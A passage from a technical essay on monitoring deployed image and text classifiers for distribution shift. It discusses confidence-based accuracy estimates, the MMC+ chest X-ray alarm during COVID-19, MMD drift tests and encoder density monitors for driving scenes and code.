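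The mix of classes is also artificial. *WILDS* selected equal numbers of normal and tumour patches for each hospital, and Guan and Zhou kept every batch at 50:50, which requires labels. They set the index's midpoint at 0.5 because of this balance. In practice, one hospital may send many more tumour patches than another, and that difference alone could change the index.

### When confidence misleads

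The idea behind the index is older. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) used average confidence to predict accuracy and found that the prediction was often too high. Its alternative, *difference of confidences*, estimates the fall in accuracy as the fall in average confidence since the reference period. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) points out that such methods need only the model's outputs and no labels from the new data.

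*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that the estimate, average confidence, equals accuracy if the model is calibrated on the current data. Calibration means that 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A hospital can check calibration on its reference sample, but the model may no longer be calibrated after a shift in the data.

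#### Confident errors

At the second new hospital, where PathGen-CLIP did well, other models made confident errors. Zheng and colleagues report each classifier's log-loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the correct class. A model that always assigned 50% to each class would score 0.69. The small network on Phikon embeddings scored 1.40, even though it classified 81.1% of patches correctly. A vision transformer trained from scratch scored 2.08, with an accuracy of 54.8%.

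The models must have made very confident mistakes to get these scores. A correct prediction adds at most 0.69 to the summed log-loss, so wrong predictions must account for most of it. Across each model's wrong predictions, the probability assigned to the correct class must have a geometric mean below 2.5%. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure at the same hospital, with an accuracy of 53.1% and a log-loss of 1.94.

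In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two chest X-ray classifiers on one hospital system's images and tested them on another's. The AUC fell by 7 to 13 points, depending on the model and the diagnosis. Average confidence in wrong predictions was between 0.70 and 0.83. Recalibrating the models on the original hospital's data raised it to between 0.74 and 0.86. The models had been slightly underconfident on that data, so recalibration pushed every probability away from 0.5, including those for wrong predictions at the new hospital.

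High confidence can also hide a failure on one diagnosis. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. One model, MedGemma, had an average confidence of 99.2% but an accuracy of 66.3%.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same problem in satellite and aerial images. They attached simple classifiers to 16 fixed encoders and added artificial cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%, but the classifiers remained overconfident, and discarding the least confident predictions no longer helped. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that confidence could not be used to detect the shift in their experiments. Movement in the embeddings was also an unreliable measure of the damage. Under the artificial alterations, embeddings moved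 less in encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images than in those pretrained on everyday photographs, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task.

Confidence also fails as a warning sign under concept shift, when the correct labels change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a model can stay confident in answers that the change has made wrong.

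#### Changes in class shares

Suppose 10% of patches at a hospital show a tumour. The model classifies 98% of normal patches correctly, with an average confidence of 96%, and 60% of tumour patches correctly, with an average confidence of 78%. Accuracy and average confidence across all patches are then both 94.2%. If the tumour share rises to 50% and nothing else changes, average confidence falls to 87% but accuracy falls to 79%, so average confidence overestimates accuracy by eight points. The index drops by 0.14, more than twice as much as at Guan and Zhou's harmful site, while the AUC stays the same.

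Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) examined an extreme case in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They trained a model on photographs with very unequal class sizes, then tested it on only the two rarest classes. Existing confidence-based methods misjudged its accuracy by an average of 27.0 percentage points. Calibrating each predicted class separately reduced that average error only to 21.7 points.

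Such methods do much better under milder conditions. Across three image classification tasks with 197 shifts, including skin images from different institutions, a combination of confidence measures estimated accuracy with an average error of 3.1 points. Li and colleagues designed their method for changes in equipment and imaging protocol, and they advise users to check that labelling practice and patient populations have not changed. They acknowledge that no method can estimate performance from unlabelled data under every shift.

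A second model may improve estimates of the deployed model's performance. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of an outside foundation model, then measures how often the deployed model agrees with the combined predictions. This gave better estimates than existing methods across several datasets. The outside model helps by making predictions about the same task, whereas an MMD test would only compare its embeddings.

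For more severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample. At a hospital where accuracy had fallen from 82% to 61%, about 50 labelled patches would usually be enough to detect the drop, provided they came from many different slides.

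## Chest X-rays through the COVID-19 pandemic: one alarm, many outcomes

PathGen-CLIP had a single task, so one AUC measured its performance at each new hospital. A chest X-ray classifier may look for nine or fourteen findings in the same image, and a change in the patients, such as the one during the COVID-19 pandemic, can make it worse at some and better at others. Researchers have since run stored X-rays from Massachusetts and Ontario through monitoring systems to see when an alarm would have gone off and how performance changed.

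### CheXstray, the predecessor

The Massachusetts system grew out of *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), which combined three signals into one score: the metadata stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the scanner settings), embeddings from an autoencoder, and the deployed model's outputs. Soin and colleagues described the score as a strong proxy for AUC.

Soin and colleagues tested their monitoring score by artificially changing a stream of Spanish X-rays from PadChest. In the main experiment, they replaced all images after a certain date with hard ones, which either had a finding but received a low model score or lacked it but received a high one. The AUC and the monitoring score worsened together. But choosing images by their model scores also changes the distribution of the model's outputs, which the monitoring score tracks, so the link was partly a result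 of how the images were chosen. Soin and colleagues had also used hard images to choose the weight of each signal. Without those weights, the monitoring score curves for mild and severe performance losses lay close together.

Next they added side views, which the model had not been trained on. The AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, then to about 0.75 once only side views remained, and the score worsened at both steps. In a third test they added three X-rays of children for every adult one, and the score dropped much more sharply than the AUC for pneumonia. They consider an alert appropriate in this case whether or not performance changes, because models of this kind are typically not cleared for use on children.

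### How MMC+ computes its score

Merkow and colleagues tested the successor, MMC+, on 90,581 chest X-ray examinations of 60,062 adults at Massachusetts General Hospital. They trained a DenseNet-121 on images from July to September 2019 to detect nine findings, used October to December as the reference period, and simulated deployment over the next 18 months. A language model extracted the correct labels from radiologists' reports, so the researchers could also calculate the AUC for each finding in every 30-day window.

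The monitoring encoder is MedImageInsight, a pretrained network for medical images that turns each X-ray into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) found that these embeddings cluster by disease. A shift in them could therefore reflect changes in disease or in equipment.

For each window, the program draws two random samples of the same size from the reference period. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the first sample and the window, then subtracts the distance between the two reference samples, which is due to chance. It repeats this 20 times and averages the results. The program does this separately for the embeddings and the nine predicted probabilities. It also compares 17 metadata fields, using the Hellinger distance for categorical fields.

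These distances have different scales, so the program subtracts each one's average in the reference period and divides by its standard deviation there. In the 2026 revision of the study, the three signals have equal weight:

$$\text{score}=\frac13\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{emb}}-0.088}{0.0023}+\frac{d_{\mathrm{out}}-0.0065}{0.00078}+m\right).$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{emb}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the embedding and output distances, and $m$ is a weighted average of the standardised metadata distances. If the embedding distance were 0.134, the output distance 0.0143 and $m$ equal to 3, the score would be (20 + 10 + 3)/3 = 11.

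A score of 10 or more counts as an alarm. Merkow and colleagues set this threshold in advance using Cantelli's inequality. Under this inequality, the probability that a quantity lies at least $k$ standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+k^2)$, whatever the shape of its distribution. In the reference period the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1, so if nothing changed, it would reach 10 in at most 1/101 of windows, or about 1%.

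That limit applies to false alarms about the data and doesn't involve the AUC. It also assumes that the reference period shows the normal mean and variation, but three months contain only three separate 30-day periods and one season.

### What happened after March 2020

The score stayed low for the first two months of 2020 and rose rapidly in mid-March, soon after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March. It then fluctuated but remained high until the data ended in mid-2021.

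The table shows how the AUC for each finding changed. The last two columns give the share of windows in which that AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its average in the reference period.

| Finding | Share of images with it, reference → later | AUC after mid-March 2020 | Within range, score below 10 | Within range, score 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 13.7% → 13.3% | Fell and stayed low | 0.711 | 0.049 |
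| Lung opacity | 43.4% → 48.9% | Rose from May | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 28.2% → 33.2% | Rose slightly | 0.907 | 0.385 |
| Other abnormality of the lung's lining | 4.8% → 4.9% | Rose, then dipped around June | 0.979 | 0.487 |
| Pneumonia | 13.8% → 16.9% | Rose slightly | 0.907 | 0.507 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 10.6% → 15.4% | Moved both ways | 0.845 | 0.810 |
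| Tubes and other support devices | 24.4% → 32.9% | Moved both ways | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 16.7% → 21.4% | Moved both ways | 1.000 | 0.885 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 2.3% → 3.3% | Fluctuated widely | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For an enlarged heart, the AUC was within its range in 71.1% of windows without an alarm, but in only 4.9% of windows with one. For edema, the figures were 84.5% and 81.0%, so the alarm was almost no help in telling whether the AUC was within its range.

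The last column counts both improvements and losses. The AUC for lung opacity was outside its range in 90% of the alarm windows, nearly as often as the AUC for an enlarged heart, but it had risen, so its low value of 0.100 in that column reflects an improvement rather than harm.

Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific indicator of changes in performance. Much of that sensitivity comes from how long the alarm was on. The proportions in the table correspond to 97 windows below the threshold and 452 at or above it, so the alarm was on 82% of the time. For edema, the AUC left its range in about 101 windows, and the alarm was on in 86 of them (85%). An alarm switched on at random for 82% of the windows would have caught about 82% of them.

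The AUC for an enlarged heart was also out of range in 29% of the windows without an alarm. If it had varied normally around the reference average, it would have been out of range in about 0.3% of them. The AUC may have started to fall before the score reached 10, or three months may have been too short to show how much the AUC usually varies.

A pneumothorax AUC that never left its range is weak evidence that the model stayed equally good at detecting pneumothorax, because few images showed one. A 30-day reference window contained about 5,000 images, of which about 117 showed a pneumothorax and about 2,160 showed a lung opacity. If both findings had an AUC of 0.80, the standard error from chance alone would be about 0.025 for pneumothorax and 0.007 for lung opacity. With a range of three standard errors, the AUC could fall by about 0.07 for pneumothorax without leaving the range, but by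 only about 0.02 for lung opacity.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of windows suggests, because each window shares 29 of its 30 days with the next and nearly all the alarms belong to one event. The table is close to a comparison of one hospital before and after the pandemic began. A monitor that raised an alarm every day from April 2020 would have produced similar numbers.

### Patients, disease and practice changed together

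The pandemic simultaneously changed the mix of patients, the rates of disease and the way X-rays were taken. Between the reference period and the following 18 months, the share of inpatients rose from 14% to 28%, and the share of images from portable machines from 28% to 51%. Edema, pneumonia and support devices became more common.

A likely cause of the fall in AUC for enlarged hearts is the growing share of *AP* images, which rose from less than 20% at first to more than 40% by mid-2020. In an AP image, the usual choice for patients in bed, the X-ray beam enters through the chest, while in a standard *PA* image it enters through the back. The heart is further from the detector in an AP image and looks larger, which makes a truly enlarged heart harder to recognise. A change in prevalence cannot explain the fall, because enlarged hearts were almost as common as before and prevalence alone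 doesn't alter the AUC. Edema, for example, became almost 50% more common with little effect on its AUC.

Merkow and colleagues present this as an argument for monitoring metadata, and a chart of view position would have been a useful clue. But view position barely affected the combined score. They weighted each metadata field by how strongly its distance correlated with AUC during the reference period, when the mix of views probably varied too little to show its importance. View position got the lowest weight of all 17 fields, 0.0008, while the number of bits per pixel got 0.0458. A rise in AP images from 20% to 40% gives a Hellinger distance of 0.156, about 35 standard deviations above normal, but adds only 0.03 to the score. The weights also leave out the sign of the correlation, so a field counts equally whether its changes accompanied better or worse performance.

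The model's AUC for lung opacity may have improved because the opacities changed. COVID-19 often clouds both lungs, and if such cases are easier to tell from healthy lungs than the faint opacities of 2019 were, the AUC would rise without any change to the model. Calculating the AUC separately for AP and PA images, and for patients with and without COVID-19, would test both explanations.

### Whether the embeddings can be judged separately

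Merkow and colleagues plot the embedding, output and metadata signals separately, and all three rise when the pandemic begins. But they compare only the combined score with the model's performance. Their results therefore can't show whether the embeddings gave a better or worse warning than the deployed model's own outputs, or whether using both was better than using the outputs alone.

Any one signal could have triggered the alarm alone by rising 30 standard deviations above normal. That means a distance of 0.157 for the embeddings, or 1.8 times their reference average, and 0.030 for the outputs, or 4.6 times theirs. The alarm could therefore go off when the outputs had hardly moved, but the combined score would look the same as if only the outputs had moved.

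A first step would be to repeat the table for each signal. However, all three signals rose together in March 2020, so the three tables might look much alike. A better test would need periods in which the embeddings shifted but the outputs did not.

### The pandemic in Ontario

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested the two kinds of signal separately, at least for artificial shifts. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga. Their deployed model was a DenseNet-121 with 14 outputs, which they adapted to local images.

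They compared three tests, all based on MMD. The encoder test used 512 numbers from an autoencoder trained on several public X-ray collections. The softmax test used the 14 predicted probabilities. The combined test joined the two lists and ran one MMD test on the result. Unlike Duo, it gives a single p-value, so an alarm doesn't show which list caused it.

To study the pandemic, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. They lengthened the periods when too few patients came in. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both after a delay, while the average AUC across findings stayed fairly stable. The main pandemic results cover only the combined test, so they don't show whether the autoencoder or the outputs detected these changes.

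The delay is partly due to the design, because two weeks after a sudden change, only about half of a 30-day period falls after the change. The moving reference also explains why this test responded to the beginning and end of a wave while the MMC+ score stayed high for more than a year. Once both periods fall within the pandemic, the test compares pandemic images with each other, so it could raise an alarm in spring and none in summer even if a model lost accuracy in March and never recovered. With a fixed reference, the alarm stays on but soon provides no new information.

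A stable average can also hide a drop in performance on one finding. If the AUC for one of 14 findings falls by 0.09 and the rest stay the same, the average falls by less than 0.007. The Ontario result therefore doesn't rule out that the pandemic reduced the model's performance on some findings.

### Artificial changes in the mix of patients

Kore and colleagues then changed one patient characteristic at a time. The reference sample had 4,000 images and reflected the hospital's usual patients. In the current sample, which was the same size, they replaced between 5% and 50% of the images with ones from a single group, such as men, inpatients or people over 65. They repeated each shift ten times.

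The combined test was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone, but the softmax test was nearly as sensitive as the combination. In contrast, Roschewitz and colleagues found that their encoders detected changes in patients much better than the softmax test did. The results may differ because an autoencoder is a weaker encoder than the self-supervised networks they used, or because 14 probabilities describe an X-ray in more detail than the output of a pneumonia classifier.

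The size of shift needed for detection varied by patient group. The combined test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% addition of inpatients or of patients over 65. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the groups differed in size. Young adults were 6% of all patients, so replacing 5% of the sample with them almost doubled their share, to 10.7%. Patients over 65 were already 62%, so a 30% addition raised their share only to 73%. Rarity can't fully explain the difference in sensitivity, though, because the tests detected additions of inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than additions of outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that unequal sensitivity could leave some groups less protected than others.

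Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images, the combined test detected a 40% addition of men, but with 500 its p-value never fell below 0.1, even at 50%. Since 500 images were enough to detect the pandemic shift, the pandemic must have changed the images or outputs far more than adding men did. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

The average AUC barely changed under most of these shifts, and average precision, recall and Brier score were also less sensitive than the drift tests. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings were more likely to show a change. An alarm could therefore seem false when judged by average performance even though the model had become worse at diagnosing one condition.

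### Nine possible verdicts on one alarm

With nine findings, a hospital can define harm in many reasonable ways, and the verdict on the Massachusetts alarm depends on the definition:

| What counts as harm | Verdict on the alarm after March 2020 |
|---|---|
| A lower AUC for an enlarged heart | Right |
| A lower AUC for lung opacity | False alarm |
| An AUC for edema outside its usual range, in either direction | Right in 19% of alarm windows |
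| A lower average AUC | Depends on the month, since the average moved both ways |
| A lower AUC for at least one finding | Right |

No threshold would fix this. The score has one value each day for all nine findings, so it cannot trigger an alarm for enlarged hearts without also triggering one for lung opacity. A better encoder would have the same limitation as long as the monitor reduced its embeddings to one number.

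The last rule in the table makes an alarm too easy to justify. If each of nine findings independently had a 10% chance of being worse than usual in a given month, at least one would be worse in 61% of months, so a monitor that raised an alarm every month would be right most of the time.

An encoder may also represent some findings better than others. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* tested five other encoders by inserting tiny marks into X-rays. A simple classifier using the main embedding could hardly detect the marks, with AUCs between 0.500 and 0.524. The same kind of embedding gave AUCs of up to 0.913 for diseases that affect the overall appearance of the chest. If MedImageInsight behaves similarly, its embeddings would change far more with heart size than with small nodules. We can't test this with the Massachusetts data because the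 researchers left out lung lesions after finding the lesion labels inconsistent.

One remedy is to monitor each output separately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses a single encoder to check the images, but keeps a separate chart for each finding reported by two commercial X-ray products. Each chart adds up evidence, patient by patient, that the odds of a positive answer have doubled or halved, adjusting for age and sex. At one British hospital trust, most findings were stable. One product began to report a type of lung opacity more often and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest.

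The staff can use these charts to see which finding to examine, but using many charts brings back the problem of multiple tests. Each has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and the study did not correct for the number of charts. Ten findings monitored in two directions make 20 charts, which, if independent, would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A correct signal may also be harmless. In Massachusetts, a chart for edema might have signalled only because more patients had it.

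### What the alarm is for

Merkow and colleagues no longer present the score as a substitute for measuring performance. They cite the Ontario results as evidence that such substitutes can fail on real data, and they treat a high score as a reason to audit the model with labeled images. On that view, the March 2020 alarm was useful because an audit of all nine findings could have revealed the problem with enlarged hearts. But the audit would need enough images showing each finding. Among 100 randomly chosen images from the later period, about 13 would show an enlarged heart and only three a pneumothorax.

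Monitoring each part of the hospital separately can narrow an audit. The emergency room's score rose sharply and stayed high, as did the score for the whole hospital. In an outpatient operating room, the data stopped for 50 days and then resumed with no lasting change.

An alarm that stays on for over a year can't be used to decide when to repeat the audit. Merkow and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a new reference period after an audit and any necessary repairs. In a demonstration, they reset the reference to October through December 2020, and the score returned to its normal range. But the classifier had not changed, and its AUC for enlarged hearts was still low. A hospital that reset the reference without checking the model would turn off the alarm without fixing the problem.

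Kore and colleagues go further and argue that detecting a change is worthwhile even when measured performance holds steady, partly because the measurement may be out of date. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts are false among men and 20% among women, and a hospital accepts up to 10% overall. With 90% men, the overall rate is 9.2%. If the mix reverses to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but an audit that still samples 90 men for every 10 women will still show 9.2%. A drift alarm would prompt the hospital to update its sample. Kore and colleagues also compare drift detection to monitoring new drugs after approval, which records who receives a drug as well as whether it causes harm.

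Their other concern is that a change in the patients can affect automatic labels. Both studies depend on such labels. Merkow's group used a language model to read the radiologists' reports, and Kore's group used an older text-analysis program. If radiologists described similar images differently once they expected COVID-19, the labels could account for some of the measured change in AUC, or some of its apparent stability.

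## Road scenes and tweets: when a separate encoder flags real trouble

A study of street photographs provides more direct evidence than the Massachusetts study on whether a separate encoder gives useful warnings on its own. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) built monitors from large pretrained image encoders and found that three driving models did better on the photographs that one of these monitors rated most familiar.

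### Scoring one photograph at a time

The reference sample came from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes that the driving models had also trained on. Keser and colleagues passed these photographs through an encoder and fitted a *density model* to the embeddings. Its value is high where reference embeddings are common and low where they are rare. A new photograph's score is the model's value at its embedding, and a score below a threshold raises an alarm.

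They compared several ways to produce the score. The simplest is the average similarity between the new embedding and every reference embedding. A Gaussian mixture model describes the reference embeddings as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A *normalizing flow* is a network that learns a reversible transformation $g$, which turns the reference embeddings into a standard normal distribution. The log-density of a new embedding $f$ is then

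$$\log p(f)=\log N\big(g(f);0,I\big)+\log\lvert\det J_g(f)\rvert.$$

The first term falls as the transformed embedding moves away from the centre. The second term, which uses $g$'s matrix of derivatives $J_g$, corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $f$. If embeddings were single numbers with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the flow would learn $g(f)=(f-10)/2$. An embedding of 10 would have a density of 0.199, and an embedding of 16 would have a density of 0.0022, about 90 times lower.

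The CLIP encoder learned from captioned images, DINO and DINOv2 from unlabeled images, and Grounding DINO from images in which people had marked and described objects.

### Which changes the monitors detected

Keser and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar photographs, then measured what share of shifted photographs it accepted. The table gives this miss rate for one version of each encoder, each used with a normalizing flow. For the real-weather tests, the reference photographs were clear-weather scenes from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in bad conditions.

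| Shift | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road, such as lost cargo | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Indian roads | 0% | 0% | 0% |

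Grounding DINO was the best at detecting most shifts, but it missed a third of the real rain scenes, many of which show wet roads and no drops on the lens. DINOv2 did poorly even though its training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC. Autoencoders trained on Cityscapes missed more than half of the road hazards and raindrop images with every scoring method, which supports the suspicion that the Ontario study's autoencoder was weak.

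Keser and colleagues also compared the encoders with scores from a segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The table gives each score's AUC for distinguishing shifted photographs from familiar ones.

| Source of the score | Road hazards | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network, distance to nearest features | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
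| Segmentation network, entropy of outputs | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Segmentation network, gradients (GradNorm) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, flow | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP, flow | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Grounding DINO, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among encoders with the same type of network, the one trained with CLIP did better on new objects, while the one with ordinary ImageNet training did better on fog and raindrops. The segmentation network's gradients nearly matched Grounding DINO on the weather changes but failed on inserted objects.

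The segmentation network's features might have done better with a flow as the density model. For inserted objects, replacing a Gaussian mixture with a flow raised Grounding DINO's AUC from 0.76 to 0.99. The gap in the table therefore can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

### Errors on Indian roads

Keser and colleagues tested whether low density was associated with errors by running three versions of DeepLabv3+, all trained on Cityscapes, on photographs from the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the photographs by their density under the Grounding DINO monitor, set aside the 25%, 50% or 75% with the lowest density, and measured performance on the rest.

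The measure was *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that have that class in both the prediction and the label by the number that have it in at least one of them, then averages over classes. If 100 pixels are labeled car and the model marks 80 pixels as car, 70 of them correctly, the result for cars is 70/(100 + 80 − 70), or about 64%.

| Photographs kept | ResNet-50 version | ResNet-101 version | MobileNetV3 version |
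|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Setting aside the least familiar three quarters of the photographs raised mIoU by 4.1 to 5.8 points. All three models improved at every step, although the monitor used nothing from any of them. A rough estimate, which treats mIoU as a simple average over photographs even though it isn't one, gives the ResNet-50 version about 49%, 44%, 40% and 40% on the four quarters, from most to least familiar. These figures suggest that the monitor's score mainly picked out an easier group and did little to separate the hardest photographs from other hard ones.

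A second measure, the share of each class's pixels that the model labels correctly, improved less. It fell slightly for the ResNet-101 and MobileNetV3 versions at the strictest setting.

The yes-or-no alarm would have been no use for this ranking, because at the threshold in the detection experiment the same monitor flagged practically every Indian photograph. The useful information was how low each score was. A car that stopped or handed over to its driver at every alarm would have done so almost everywhere in India. Keser and colleagues also acknowledge that removing photographs from the calculation amounts to assuming a perfect backup driver.

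Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The first is with a filter based on the segmentation model's own confidence. This would be a harder baseline to beat than removing photographs at random, which should leave mIoU about the same on average. The second is with the same encoder filter applied to German photographs. The familiar photographs may just show emptier streets, which are easier for any model, and this comparison would show whether the filter picks out easy scenes in the German set too.

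### Another model's errors, in computer code

A study of software flaws comes closer to providing the missing comparison with the model's confidence. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Coder to distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. They monitored it with CodeBERT, a much smaller network, by measuring how far each function's CodeBERT embedding lay from its nearest neighbour in the training data.

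The 1,690 test functions were sorted into ten equal groups by this distance. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. The encoder's distance therefore indicated a loss of accuracy that Qwen's confidence barely reflected.

Distance was a weak signal of error for individual functions. A randomly chosen misclassified function was farther from the training data than a randomly chosen correctly classified one only 55.6% of the time. Distance also ranked distribution shifts in the wrong order. Functions with flaws disclosed in 2024 lay farther from the training data than functions from unfamiliar projects, but a classifier built on CodeBERT was more accurate on the 2024 functions (57.4% versus 51.7%).

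### From single items to whole samples

The driving monitor and the code monitor both score one item at a time, whereas an MMD test compares two samples. The operator of a driving fleet could test a whole sample by counting alarms. A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar photographs should flag about 50 in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the photographs are independent. If it flags 120, the images have probably changed. But successive video frames are far from independent, so the operator would need to count journeys or locations instead of frames.

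A count like this could still miss some changes that MMD detects, such as the fall in the share of women among the PadChest patients. A density score might have flagged few of those X-rays, because each one resembled many in the reference sample. But a score for each image shows which ones to label first, and an MMD test does not.

The driving and code results support the claim that a separate encoder's embeddings can contain information about another model's errors. They do not give a false-alarm rate for a test that compares samples of these embeddings, or establish that a larger distance between two samples means a larger loss.

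Evidence on that last point conflicts. *TabMF* (2026) embedded whole tables of data and compared the distance between the original and shifted data with published drops in accuracy. Over nine prediction tasks, the rank correlation was 0.933, so the two orderings nearly matched. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found the opposite for detectors of AI-written text. When they were tested on texts from other language models, greater distance from the ChatGPT texts used in training was associated with a smaller loss of AUC, by all three distance measures.

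### Tweets with two kinds of label

Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) give an early example in text in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*. They studied Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 2009 for training programs to recognise positive and negative sentiment. Its creators labelled the 1.6 million training tweets automatically, treating a smiling emoticon as positive and a frowning one as negative, then deleted the emoticons. The test set consists of 359 tweets on chosen subjects, labelled by hand.

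Vargas and colleagues passed both sets of tweets through six pretrained language models and plotted the two main components of the embeddings. The sets were visibly separate in five of the six plots. Vargas and colleagues call this method qualitative and ran no formal two-sample test on the plots. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell from a tweet's GPT-2 embedding which set the tweet came from, and the classifier was right 91.4% of the time.

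The difference between the sets may have had nothing to do with sentiment. A linear classifier could identify the source 86.9% of the time using features from a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. When Vargas and colleagues used the same kind of features to recognise sentiment, accuracy was only 57.8%.

#### What the difference cost GPT-2

They then trained GPT-2 to recognise sentiment in two ways. *Fine-tuning* adjusts all the weights, while a *linear probe* trains only a new last layer. When they trained on hand-labelled tweets, they held out 59 for testing and repeated the experiment on 50 random splits.

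| Training | Accuracy on held-out automatic labels | Accuracy on hand-labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 20,000 automatically labelled tweets | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Linear probe on 20,000 automatically labelled tweets | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Linear probe on 300 hand-labelled tweets | – | 86.3% |

Vargas and colleagues emphasise that the probe trained on 300 hand-labelled tweets beat full fine-tuning on 20,000 automatically labelled ones. The margin is 2.2 points, or about eight of the 359 tweets. Their significance test gave a p-value of 0.007, but it compared repeated runs that all drew on the same small set, so it doesn't account for chance in which tweets that set included. The difference between the two probes is clearer. They used the same method, but the one trained on hand-labelled tweets scored 7.6 points higher with far less data, so the source of the training data did matter.

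For monitoring, though, the relevant comparison is between the two columns. Suppose a company had fine-tuned GPT-2 on the automatically labelled tweets and then used it on tweets like the hand-labelled ones. A test on the embeddings would have raised an alarm, but measured accuracy would have risen from 83.5% to 84.1%. By the definition of harm used so far, the shift would have been harmless. The deployed model is less accurate only in comparison with a different model trained on better data.

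Errors in the automatic labels could hide a real drop in accuracy. Some tweets with a frowning emoticon contain congratulations, for instance. If 5% of the automatic labels were wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 83.5% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 87%, and accuracy would have fallen three points with the move to hand-labelled tweets. Nobody has measured the error rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alarm was false.

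GPT-2 was also both the encoder and the model doing the task, so its results provide little evidence about a separate encoder. The driving and code studies provide much better evidence.

### Why low density went with errors

One explanation is that Indian roads differ so much from German ones, in their vehicles, objects and layouts, that the change may affect almost any network. The encoder would then be measuring how unusual a scene is, and unusual scenes would tend to be hard for the driving model.

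Alternatively, the encoder and the driving model may depend on the same properties of the image. Grounding DINO learned to locate objects, and a segmentation network has to find many of the same objects. Keser and colleagues ranked the Indian photographs only with Grounding DINO. DINOv2 also flagged every Indian scene, but it detected fog and inserted objects poorly. Repeating the ranking with DINOv2 would help show how much the choice of encoder matters.

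The choice of test cases could also have produced the link between alarms and errors. Driving benchmarks include fog, darkness and objects in the road because engineers expect them to cause trouble. If nearly every shift in a collection is harmful, even a monitor that responds to any change will seem to predict harm. Such a collection leaves out cases like the two pathology hospitals, which had similar alarms but opposite results. In the driving study, the evidence for a link to errors also comes only from Indian roads, because Keser and colleagues did not measure how much the fog, rain or inserted objects hurt the segmentation models.

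### A control with harmless shifts

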